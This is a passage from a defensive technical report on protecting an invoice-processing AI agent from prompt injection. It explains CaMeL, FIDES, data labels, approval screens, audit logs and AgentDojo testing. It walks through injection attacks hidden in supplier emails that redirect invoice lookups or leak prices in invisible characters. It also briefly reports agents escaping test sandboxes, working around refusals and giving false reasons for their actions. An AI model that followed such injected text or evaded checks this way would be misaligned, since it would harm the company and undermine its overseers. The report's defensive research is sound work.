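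Meta's suggestion to remove one property doesn't work well for Dana's request. Accepting mail only from trusted senders wouldn't help, because Northfield is a genuine supplier. Without the invoices, the agent couldn't answer anyone. Writing only to trusted recipients would still permit the leak, since Northfield is one of them. The remaining option is for Dana to read every message before it goes out. The tests show that the agent is exposed, but they don't cover which data may go to whom.

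### Six designs and what they give up

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They propose six patterns for restricting an agent so that untrusted text, once taken in, cannot trigger any action with harmful effects.

| Pattern | At the invoice company | What the agent can no longer do |
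|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns Dana's words into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the results | Answer from what a tool returned |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any email | Choose different calls after reading |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and returns only a yes or no, and a second step acts on the answers | Handle work that doesn't split into separate emails and short answers |
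| Dual LLM | One model reads emails but has no tools, while another calls tools but never sees the emails | React directly to what a supplier wrote |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program first, including the calls to a reading model | Take steps that the program didn't foresee |
| Context minimization | The program deletes Dana's wording once the model has turned it into a database query | Adapt the answer to how she asked |

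The last pattern protects against manipulation by users rather than by emails. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. If the system removes the customer's text before the model writes its offer, the text can't affect the price.

Fixing the agent's plan in advance isn't enough to solve Dana's problem. The plan would be to read the mail, look up an invoice and reply. Northfield's hidden line can't add a call to this plan, but it can still affect which invoice the agent looks up. The paper describes a similar case in which an assistant can only find and move files, yet an attacker can still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

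Map-reduce is stricter. In one of the paper's examples, an agent searches a folder for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A separate model checks each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can then use a malicious file to get that file included in the email, but could also do this by submitting a real invoice.

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, also keeps instructions in an email away from the model that acts. But the model that reads the email can still write a bad reply. If it has read both the email and Brightwater's invoice, it might hide the prices in characters that Dana's screen doesn't display. To stop this, the system has to track which data went into the reply.

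### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) combines the dual LLM pattern with a program written in advance and labels on the data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes how CaMeL works and extends it. CaMeL would handle Dana's request in five steps.

1. **Trusted request.** A "privileged" model receives Dana's request and the tool descriptions, but no emails.
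2. **Generated program.** This model writes a program in a restricted form of Python, and ordinary software called an interpreter runs it. Nothing in an email can add a line to it afterwards.
3. **Quarantined reading.** A second model, which has no tools, reads each email and returns an answer in the required form. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, and the privileged model never sees it.
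4. **Data labels.** The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
5. **Policy check.** Before each tool call, a short function written by the company's developers examines the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

An invented program for the morning's mail might look like this:

```python
for mail in read_mail(folder="suppliers", date="today"):
    number = quarantined_model("Which invoice is this about?", mail, int)
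    invoice = read_invoice(number)
    reply = quarantined_model("Answer the question from this invoice.",
                              [mail, invoice], str)
    send_mail(to=mail.sender, body=reply)
```

Northfield's real question is about invoice 48213, but the hidden line can make the quarantined model return 51877, the number of Brightwater's latest invoice. The interpreter reads that invoice because Dana is allowed to see it, and the quarantined model writes a reply containing the prices. The attack has now succeeded against the model, but the labels can still block it.

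| Value | Came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield's email | Northfield | Dana, Northfield |
| Invoice 48213 | Invoice database | Dana, Northfield |
| Invoice 51877 | Invoice database | Dana, Brightwater |
| Reply using the email and 48213 | Northfield and the database | Dana, Northfield |
| Reply using the email and 51877 | Northfield and the database | Dana |

A result may be read only by people who are allowed to read all the data used to produce it. The policy for send_mail requires the recipient to be one of those people, so the legitimate reply is sent and the reply containing the prices is blocked. The check doesn't depend on the text of the reply, so it also works if the prices are written in invisible characters.

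The "came from" label is more useful for update_invoice. One of CaMeL's test policies allows a password change only if the new password comes from the user. If the company applied the same rule to due dates, the agent could never enter dates that suppliers proposed by email, and entering those dates is a large part of its job. A sensible compromise would accept a due date from the supplier named on the invoice if it is within 60 days of the old one, and refuse bank details from any email.

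CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to check the whole program before it runs. CaMeLoT converts the program into a set of possible states and searches for a path through them that breaks a rule. At the invoice company, a rule might be that every changed due date must eventually lead to a confirmation email. If CaMeLoT finds a path where a date changes and no email follows, it sends that path back to the model, which can repair the program before any tool is called. CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies that the team examined for the AgentDojo benchmark. The other six depend on facts known only when the program runs, such as who has access to a file at that moment.

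The same study shows that such strictness also blocks legitimate tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and no attacks, CaMeL completed 49 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. It blocked 26, and in the other 22 the program ran but didn't do what the user wanted. A better model would probably write better programs, but many of the blocked tasks would still break the policies.

### Labels in FIDES

FIDES, described by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, comes from Microsoft and keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses each call after seeing the last result. Information-flow control is a method from the 1970s that labels data and restricts where it may go. In FIDES each value has an integrity label, which is trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists its permitted readers. The system combines labels as follows:

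trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

{Dana, Northfield} ⊔ {Dana, Brightwater} = {Dana}

The symbol ⊔, called a join, gives the least restrictive label that still respects both originals.

The conversation also has a label. Once the model reads Northfield's email, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and so does every call the model proposes afterward. An agent that relied on labels alone would therefore lose most of its useful tools after the first email. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it.

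The policies come in two basic forms. The first permits an action only if the decision to take it, and the arguments that matter, are based on trusted data. The second permits a message only if all its recipients may read its contents. A company can require both or accept either. If either is enough, Dana can tell the agent to send a Brightwater invoice to an outside auditor who isn't on the list of readers, because the instruction came from her. An instruction in a supplier's email can't make the agent do this.

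Sometimes the agent's next step depends on what an email contains. For the due date on invoice 48213, it depends on whether the supplier agreed. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, and it records this restriction in the answer's label. One bit is too small to hold an instruction, so the company's policy may let the agent act on it. The main model can also open the whole email, but then the conversation becomes untrusted. CaMeL offers no such choice, because its privileged model finishes planning before the program reads anything.

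### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using an attack that names the agent's tools and tells it which ones to call. Against an agent without defences, 152 attacks succeeded. That number fell to 20 when the model had to choose its tools before reading anything, and to zero when the policies were switched on.

That zero means no attack broke the policies. AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers discounted them after reviewing them by hand. The discounted cases included attacks that altered a message's text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything confidential. A company might well object to its agent sending an altered message, so it should read the policies before relying on the figure.

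The policies also stopped a good deal of legitimate work. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| GPT-4o on AgentDojo | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and policies, without variables | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four groups, completion falls from 84% with no defence to 50% with FIDES, and to 42% with labels but no variables. With o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES's lead over the labels-only version grew from 8 points to 16, because o1 made better use of the variables. Both models date from 2024, and current ones should do better still.

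Better models won't remove all the losses, however. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES blocks because prompt injections work the same way. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that an email and calendar assistant will rarely need to choose its actions from untrusted text. The benchmark supports this for office tasks, only 5% of which require the agent to see data before choosing its next step. The share is 44% for banking tasks, and an invoice agent does both kinds of work.

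The added time and expense are less clear. Each question to the quarantined model adds a step, which takes time and uses more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Costa and colleagues didn't try to make FIDES efficient and give no figure for the overhead, so a company would have to measure it on its own requests.

### Successors in 2026

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) argues that comparisons like this one are unfair to FIDES because they compare a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected one that may do anything. In practice, a company would have people approve an unprotected agent's important actions, so the company should also count how many approvals each design needs.

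Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES by telling the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten jobs, Dana can read and endorse it once rather than approve ten separate calls. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when no human stepped in, and cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It needed no approvals on WASP, another benchmark, where tasks never require the agent to base its next step on untrusted text.

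Endorsement makes everything in the email trusted, though, including any hidden white text. The approval screen would have to show Dana the same text the model receives, without the formatting that hides part of it.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies labels to an agent's shell, where one command can read many files and contact several servers. Nobody can reliably predict what such a command will do, so Flowsh tracks which files it reads as it runs and holds back file changes until they have been checked against the policy. It checks network requests before they are sent, because they can't be undone. Compared with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office-type work and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Task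 completion fell by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points respectively. In a separate test without approvals, none of 19 attack cases succeeded, even though the researchers let the attacker dictate the model's output after the injection. If the invoice company had kept the run_code tool, this approach would be a better way to control it than a fixed list of permitted sites.

These ideas have also begun to reach products. In *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), Microsoft announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has also described prototypes for GitHub Copilot's command-line agent and for MCP. Developers can now try the method without implementing it from a research paper, but they still have to supply labels and policies for their own data.

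The invoice company could start more simply by having a developer write the program for a common request, such as answering the morning's mail, by hand, as with its permission policies. The program would use a model only to read the emails and draft the replies, and it would check that every invoice used in a reply belongs to the supplier receiving that reply. This gives most of CaMeL's protection for that request without a planning model. Unusual requests would still need a planning model, or Dana would have to handle them.

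### Searching documents

Labels also matter when an agent searches documents, because the search can give the model text that the user has no right to see. Suppose the company adds an index of supplier contracts, divided among the 40 employees as the invoices are. The search has to apply Dana's rights before any passage reaches the model. Instructing the model to ignore other people's contracts isn't a control, because those contracts would already be in its context.

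It is better to restrict the search to the contracts Dana may read before ranking the matches. If the software instead finds the ten best matches among all contracts and then discards those she may not read, on average only one in 40 remains, so she would usually get nothing. A developer might then be tempted to loosen the filter.

An index usually holds its own copy of the access rights, which can go out of date. If Dana hands a supplier over to a colleague on Monday and the index updates on Friday, she can search that supplier's contracts for four more days. The software can prevent this by checking the current rights at the source before it returns a passage. A summary of two contracts should also be open only to people who may read both, and the agent shouldn't give Dana an answer it saved for a colleague.

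None of this protects the model from the contents of a document the user is allowed to read, as in the EchoLeak attack. Dana is allowed to read Northfield's contract, but Northfield wrote it, so its text is untrusted. The index therefore needs to record who wrote each passage as well as who may read it. For agents that must avoid untrusted input altogether, Meta recommends filtering sources by author.

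### Memory as a source of untrusted text

An agent's memory has the same problem, except that the text takes effect some time after it arrives. On Monday, the agent reads in Northfield's email that the company has a new bank account, and saves this as a note. On Thursday, Dana asks the agent to pay Northfield. The note brings untrusted input into a session that also has sensitive data and the power to pay. The session still seems to pass the Rule of Two, because the agent hasn't read any email in it.

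The company can prevent this by saving the label along with the text. Flowsh, by Kim and colleagues, does this for files. When a command writes a file, Flowsh stores the combined label of everything the command read, and any later command that opens the file inherits that label, even in a new conversation. Without stored labels, the system would have to give every old file the most restrictive label and ask for more approvals. With its label saved, the note about the bank account would still be untrusted on Thursday, and the payment policy would block its use.

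Ordinary databases can act as memory too. If the agent copies a sentence from Northfield's email into the comments on an invoice, the next read_invoice call returns it as company data. In the design by Costa and colleagues, whatever a tool writes inherits the label of the call and its arguments, but an existing invoice database probably has nowhere to store that label. The company could add a field for the origin of each comment, or treat all comments as untrusted.

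Many agents save space in long conversations by replacing the early part with a summary. The summary should inherit the strictest labels of the text it replaces, because an injected instruction can remain in the summary after the original email is gone.

### What the guarantees leave out

The guarantees cover which actions an agent takes and where data goes, but they don't make the content true. Northfield's hidden line could make the quarantined model report that Northfield had accepted 30 June when it had offered 31 May. The guarantees wouldn't prevent this, because reading the email, reporting a date and updating the invoice are all permitted. Costa and colleagues mention an email that makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which breaks no rule but leaves the user uninformed. A policy can require trusted arguments, but then a person has to confirm every date.

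They also depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues work out an email's readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. The paper mentions that a company might upgrade a document to trusted after a classifier finds no attack in it, but the guarantee would then be only as reliable as the classifier. At the invoice company, the most likely mistake is to label everything in the invoice database as trusted, even though suppliers wrote much of the text.

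CaMeL and FIDES both assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. If Dana copies a paragraph from Northfield's email into her request, the system treats any hidden instruction in it as hers. The guarantee also excludes malicious tool servers and mistakes by the planning model.

FIDES controls what a message contains, but an outsider can still infer confidential information from the agent's behaviour. If the agent replies to Northfield only when Brightwater's price is below $12, the reply reveals something about the price, whatever its wording. One such yes-or-no signal reveals one bit, but ten can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would rule out nearly all outgoing calls after the agent had read something confidential.

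Finally, a user can approve an exception, and the policy then no longer protects that action. Better information would make a bad approval less likely. Microsoft suggests that the approval request show where the untrusted text came from and who would gain access to the data. Dana would then see that a message based on Brightwater's invoice was about to go to Northfield. She is much more likely to refuse that than a bare request to email a supplier she writes to every week.

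## Approving actions, keeping records and withdrawing access

Dana can study a warning like that only if she doesn't get one every few minutes. If the 40 employees each give the agent ten tasks a day, and each task takes five tool calls, the agent takes 2,000 actions a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them all would take 16.7 hours, more than two full working days. Reviewing 30 selected actions would take 15 minutes. The company has to decide which 30 a person should review and leave the other 1,970 to fixed rules.

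### Choosing the actions

The choice depends on whether the company can undo the action, how much money is at stake, how sensitive the data is, and whether anything leaves the company.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Money at stake | Sensitivity | Leaves the company? | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one of Dana's invoices | Nothing to undo | None | High | No | None |
| Move a due date by up to 60 days | Yes, if it kept the old date | Little | Low | No | None, but someone checks a sample |
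| Send a supplier details of its own invoice | No | Little | Low | Yes | None, if the data labels allow it |
| Send an attachment, or write to a new address | No | Unknown | Possibly high | Yes | Dana |
| Pay up to $1,000 | Not reliably | Some | Low | Yes | Dana |
| Pay more than $1,000 | Not reliably | A lot | Low | Yes | A second person |

Reading a confidential invoice needs no approval because data leaks only when the agent sends it out, and that is a better point to stop it. If the agent makes about 20 payments and sends ten unusual messages a day, following the table results in the 30 reviews.

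The company can also make some actions easier to undo. If it holds outgoing email for ten minutes and sends the day's payments at 4 pm, someone who notices a mistake in time can still cancel the email or payment.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want a system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. If the model made that decision, an email that misled it into making a payment could also mislead it into not asking for approval. The company could write a Cedar policy that forbids every create_payment call unless the gateway has attached a valid approval. The agencies also want a person to review any request to delete logs.

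When a user's request is vague, the approval request should also show which details the agent chose itself. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. If Dana asks the agent to pay "the Northfield invoice" and there are three, the approval request should make clear that the agent, not Dana, chose which one to pay.

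### What the approver must see

The approver needs to see the exact tool and parameters, taken from the call that the gateway is holding, instead of the agent's summary. A summary such as "Routine payment to Northfield, as agreed" describes a genuine payment and a fraudulent one equally well.

Even checking the exact call may not be enough to decide whether to approve it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note make the agent copy raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

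They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact parameters as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original rule and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
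| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two screens could be chance. Judging by the times, a proper review takes about 30 seconds, and a company that allows only 15 will get the results in the first row. In real use, far fewer than half of requests would be attacks, so reviewers would probably miss a larger share of them.

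The monitoring software behind the fourth screen worked better when it blocked suspicious actions outright than when it left the decision to a person. With blocking, the rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. There is little reason to send a person a case that a fixed rule can settle.

For Dana's $1,800 payment, a good screen might contain the following.

| On the screen | Where it comes from |
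|---|---|
| Pay $1,800.00 to Northfield, account ending 4471 | The held call and the supplier record |
| Dana asked: "Pay invoice 48213" | Dana's own message |
| The invoice is for $1,800.00 and unpaid, and the bank details are two years old | The invoice service |
| Before this call, the agent read one email from outside the company | The gateway's log |
| The company can cancel until 4 pm | The payment service |

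The approval should cover only this exact call and work only once. The gateway can store a fingerprint of the tool and parameters when it shows the approval screen, then check the call against it just before running it. Otherwise, a misled agent could get approval for $1,800 and then send $4,800.

An approval request can be technically accurate but still hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that script to run.

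Approval screens should also never ask for a password. NIST warns that agents can use elicitation, MCP's feature for asking the user questions, to request credentials, and could then impersonate that user.

### How often people approve without looking

The best recent measurements come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. A high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, but users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, which suggests that they examine some requests much more closely than others.

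In a better test of human approval, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Dana would get 50 prompts a day if she had to approve every action.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Dana. Anthropic also had an interest in the comparison, because it makes auto mode, the automated reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Those users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Still,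 13.6% is so low that manual approval would look weak even if these objections explained much of the result.

Many users stop reviewing actions altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer that they can barely control. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its automated reviewer, auto mode, detected the danger but wrongly inferred consent, for example by treating "clean up the PR" as approval for a command that overwrote the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

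Letting employees write their own standing rules may not help much. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested rules written by people without a software background for consequences such as spending, sending and deleting. According to the summary by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *Let the Agent Do It?*, across 113 participants these rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or automated review, and people explicitly approved most of the overreach. The invoice company should therefore have its security and finance teams write the rules.

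Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may approve out of fatigue. If Dana approves five payments to Northfield in a row, the system shouldn't offer to approve the sixth for her.

Refusals also need to be designed. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine of Amazon Security describes agents that, when refused, look for another way to get the same result. He reports much better results when the agent is also given the reason. Dana's screen could therefore let her choose between "not this payment" and "no payments for this task", and the gateway could enforce the second. Claude Code stops the model and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, which is a sensible rule for an invoice agent too.

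### How much autonomy an agent should have

The six agencies would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks because agents can behave unexpectedly, act differently when tested, and work faster than people can monitor. They also consider current tests too immature to resolve these concerns, since small changes in wording can alter the results and few tests resemble real use. Until testing improves, they put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

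In the summary of its submission to NIST, AWS argues that the benefits of agents clearly outweigh the risks in many fields. It proposes that people first decide on high-consequence operations, including payments, while the company records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the record for one type of operation stays good, the company lets the agent perform those operations with review afterwards, and eventually with full autonomy. AWS objects to requiring human approval for every action because reviewers then approve by reflex and take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing. It also accepts that a company may have to reduce an agent's autonomy again, and that some limits should be permanent.

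Like AWS, the agencies recommend widening an agent's access and independence in stages. But they want controls that keep an agent approved for low-risk work from progressing to riskier work by itself. Their advice does not allow for an agent that pays suppliers, however good its record, while AWS's does. Both have reasons to favor their own approach, since AWS sells services for running agents, while the agencies are responsible for national security and gain nothing when a finance department works faster.

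AWS doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, but the company can estimate it. An agent that makes an average of one mistake per 1,000 cases has about a 5% chance of getting 3,000 in a row right, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So 3,000 checked cases without a mistake are good evidence that the true error rate is below 1 in 1,000. The company could collect that many in 15 working days at 200 due-date changes a day, but would need 150 working days at 20 payments a day.

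Stricter standards soon become impractical. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a roundup of the submissions to NIST, reports that Princeton researchers want 99.9% to 99.999% reliability for critical infrastructure. Demonstrating 99.999% would take about 300,000 cases without a mistake, or 60 years of the company's payments.

The quality of the evidence matters as much as the amount. AWS's record compares the agent's recommendations with people's decisions, but a reviewer who approves 97% of requests by reflex will agree with almost any agent. Before removing an approval, the company should have the following for that type of operation:

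- outcomes that someone checked against the original documents, without first seeing the agent's answer;
- enough cases since the last change to the model, its instructions or its tools;
- results from deliberate attacks, because a quiet month may only mean that nobody tried;
- a successful trial of undoing the action.

A serious mistake, or a successful attack in a test, should bring the approval back.

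The company should also consider how much time it would save by removing an approval. Approving 200 due-date changes takes 100 minutes a day, and a wrong date is usually easy to correct, so this approval is worth removing once the evidence supports it. Approving 20 payments takes only ten minutes, and no plausible record would justify giving up that check to save so little time. The agencies' limit is the better starting point for this company, and AWS's method is a reasonable way to decide what comes next.

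### What to record

Evidence of this kind depends on good records. The gateway already logs each call's user, agent, tool, parameters and policy decision, and the company should add any approval and the result. For Dana's payment, the entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-04T10:03:20Z",
  "run": "7731",
  "user": "dana",
  "agent": "invoice-agent",
  "versions": { "model": "m-12", "policy": "p-14" },
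  "inputs": ["mail-5520:outside", "invoice-48213:internal"],
  "tool": "create_payment",
  "parameters": { "invoice": 48213, "amount_cents": 180000 },
  "policy": { "decision": "allow", "rule": "payment-with-approval" },
  "approval": { "by": "morgan", "at": "2026-12-04T10:03:05Z",
                "call": "9f2c41" },
  "result": { "status": "scheduled", "reference": "P-90417" },
  "stated_reason": "The supplier confirmed the amount."
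}
```

| Field | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| run | Which other calls belonged to the same task |
| user, agent | That the agent acted, and for whom |
| versions | Whether the mistake began with an update |
| inputs | What the model had read before the call, and whether an outsider wrote it |
| parameters | Exactly what the agent asked for |
| policy | Which rule let the call through |
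| approval | Who approved it, when, and the fingerprint of the call on that person's screen |
| result | How to find the payment and cancel it |
| stated_reason | What the model gave as its reason, which may be wrong |

For update_invoice, the result should include the old value, because the company can't restore the previous due date without it. The log entry refers to the email by number, because copying the email would create a second store of confidential mail that many administrators can read. The log should not contain any tokens or passwords.

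The agent must not be able to change the log. AWS compares this to not letting employees edit their own audit records, and the six agencies recommend running agents in environments with no write access to logs. At the invoice company, the gateway can write the entries to a separate cloud account where the agent's role has no permissions. The payment service should also keep its own log, because a payment that appears there but not in the gateway's log must have bypassed the gateway.

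#### Why a stated reason isn't proof

A model writes its explanation as it writes any other text, by continuing what came before, so the explanation isn't guaranteed to match what led to the call. An attacker's email can also dictate the explanation, for example by telling the model to write that the supplier confirmed the amount. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages before its automated reviewer judges an action, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, including those messages and the tool results made the reviewer worse at catching agents that went beyond their instructions.

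An investigator can still check the stated reason. If it mentions a confirmation and email 5520 contains none, the reason is false, and the email is worth examining more closely. The investigator can also repeat the task in a test system, with and without the email. A single repeat proves little, but if the agent makes the payment in 18 of 20 runs with the email and in none of 20 without it, the email very probably caused the payment, whatever reason the model gave.

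### Withdrawing access

The company should decide in advance what counts as an incident. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft both think the existing US government definitions poorly fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. A procedure that starts only when someone detects an intruder would not start if the company's own agent used valid permissions to change 300 due dates.

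Once someone raises the alarm, the company can take five steps.

1. **Stop the session.** An administrator ends the agent's program, any code it started and any other agents it passed work to. Closing Dana's chat window isn't enough. The administrator also cancels scheduled payments and held mail, and saves a copy of the session for the investigation.
2. **Revoke the tokens.** This includes refresh tokens and every token from an earlier exchange, because cancelling Dana's login may not cancel those.
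3. **Disable the agent's identity.** Anyone who has copied the agent's credentials could otherwise sign in again and request new tokens. A forbid rule at the gateway adds a second barrier. All 40 employees lose the agent at this point, so they need a way to do urgent work by hand.
4. **Replace exposed secrets.** The company changes every password and key that the agent could have read, even if the log doesn't show that it used them. An agent that had a general tool for running code may have read secrets without leaving an entry.
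5. **Reverse the changes.** Staff use the log to restore old values, starting with the most recent change, and check first whether a colleague has since corrected the record. They can't recall a sent email, so they have to tell the recipient, and they can only ask the bank to return a completed payment. They also delete anything false that the agent saved in its memory, or it may repeat the mistake when it restarts.

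The second step doesn't work at services that accept a credential until it expires. An attacker making 10 calls a second can continue until then, so the credential's lifetime limits the damage.

| Lifetime left | Calls at 10 a second | Calls at 1 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 3,600 |
| 15 minutes | 9,000 | 900 |
| 5 minutes | 3,000 | 300 |

At 10 calls a second, an agent can make 9,000 calls before a 15-minute credential expires, and it could read all 5,000 of Dana's invoices one at a time in less than nine minutes. A limit of one call a second reduces the total to 900 calls. The company therefore needs both short credential lifetimes and rate limits. It should also have the services behind the gateway refuse the agent's identity directly, since they may go on accepting its credentials.

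The table leaves out the time before anyone notices the problem. If an employee takes ten minutes to spot it and call an administrator, the attacker will already have made 6,000 calls at the faster rate. The six agencies therefore recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The company might suspend the agent's write access after ten refused calls in a minute, or as soon as it tries to change bank details. A false alarm would delay the finance department's work, but staff can restore the access in minutes.

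## Testing whether the access controls work

A rule that suspends the agent's write access after ten refused calls in a minute is easy to test with a script. The script sends ten forbidden calls within a minute, then a normally permitted update, which should fail. The test doesn't involve the model, so the result holds however the model behaves.

Whether the access controls block forbidden calls is a separate question from how often the model attempts them, and a single test can easily confuse the two. Suppose a tester plants a malicious email, the agent reads it, and no money leaves the company. The payment service may have refused the call, or the model may have ignored the email. If the model ignored it, the tester can't tell whether the payment service would have paid. The company therefore needs both direct tests, which send forbidden calls to the controls without a model, and attack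 trials, which try to mislead the whole agent.

### Direct tests

The tester signs in as a test employee, gets genuine tokens and sends calls that the controls should refuse. The tester sends some calls to the gateway and others directly to the systems behind it, to simulate an attacker who has bypassed the gateway.

| Call | Sent to | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Read a colleague's invoice with Dana's token | Invoice service | Refused |
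| Pay with a token issued for the invoice service | Payment service | Refused |
| Pay $5,000.01 | Gateway | Refused |
| Pay with the amount missing | Gateway | Refused |
| Pay $4,900 on an invoice for $1,800 | Payment service | Refused |
| Call delete_invoice, for which nobody has written a rule | Gateway | Refused |
| Make four approved payments of $5,000 at the same moment, with a daily limit of $15,000 | Payment service | Three accepted, one refused |

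The delete_invoice call tests whether the gateway denies anything that no rule permits. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AWS and SANS, which trains security staff, regard this default denial as the real control.

A forbidden call can fail for reasons unrelated to the access control being tested. If the tester mistypes the invoice number, the gateway rejects the $5,000.01 payment without ever applying the limit. If the payment service is down, every call fails, and the service would pass every test in the table except the last. Each forbidden call therefore needs a matching permitted call that differs in one detail, such as an approved payment of exactly $5,000, and the permitted call has to succeed. The tester should also check the payment ledger, because a badly written service can return an error after it has sent the money.

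A script can test far more cases than a person would. If each of the 40 employees tries to read one invoice belonging to each of the other 39, the script makes 40 × 39 = 1,560 calls, which take 26 minutes at one call a second. This would catch a rule that works for Dana but fails for two colleagues who once shared a supplier. Making each call once is usually enough, because ordinary software gives the same answer to the same request. But the script should repeat tests of simultaneous payments many times, because the result can depend on which payment arrives first.

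The company should run most of these tests in a copy of the system with invented suppliers and a fake bank. But a copy can have different settings from the original, and an unintended open internet connection let Anthropic's models out of their cybersecurity tests. The company should therefore run some harmless tests in production too, such as trying to read a dummy invoice that belongs to a test account.

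### How AgentDojo measures an agent

Attack trials need realistic work, a planted attack and a reliable way to tell what happened. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark behind several results earlier in this report, provides all three, and a company can copy its design. It has 97 user tasks across four simulated workplaces. The software records each workplace's state, such as the contents of an inbox or an account balance, and the agent reads and changes that state through tools.

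Each workplace also has attacker goals. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same workplace, which produces 629 test cases.

| Workplace | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Cases | Example of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40 | 6 | 240 | Count today's appointments; send out a security code |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | Invite a colleague; send another one a phishing link |
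| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London; book the most expensive in Paris |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Pay a bill from a file; send the attacker as much money as possible |

The attack text goes where an outsider's text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then compares the state before and after the run to check whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's. Many other benchmarks use a language model to judge the outcome, but Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because an attack that fools the agent may also fool the judge.

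They report three measures:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking;
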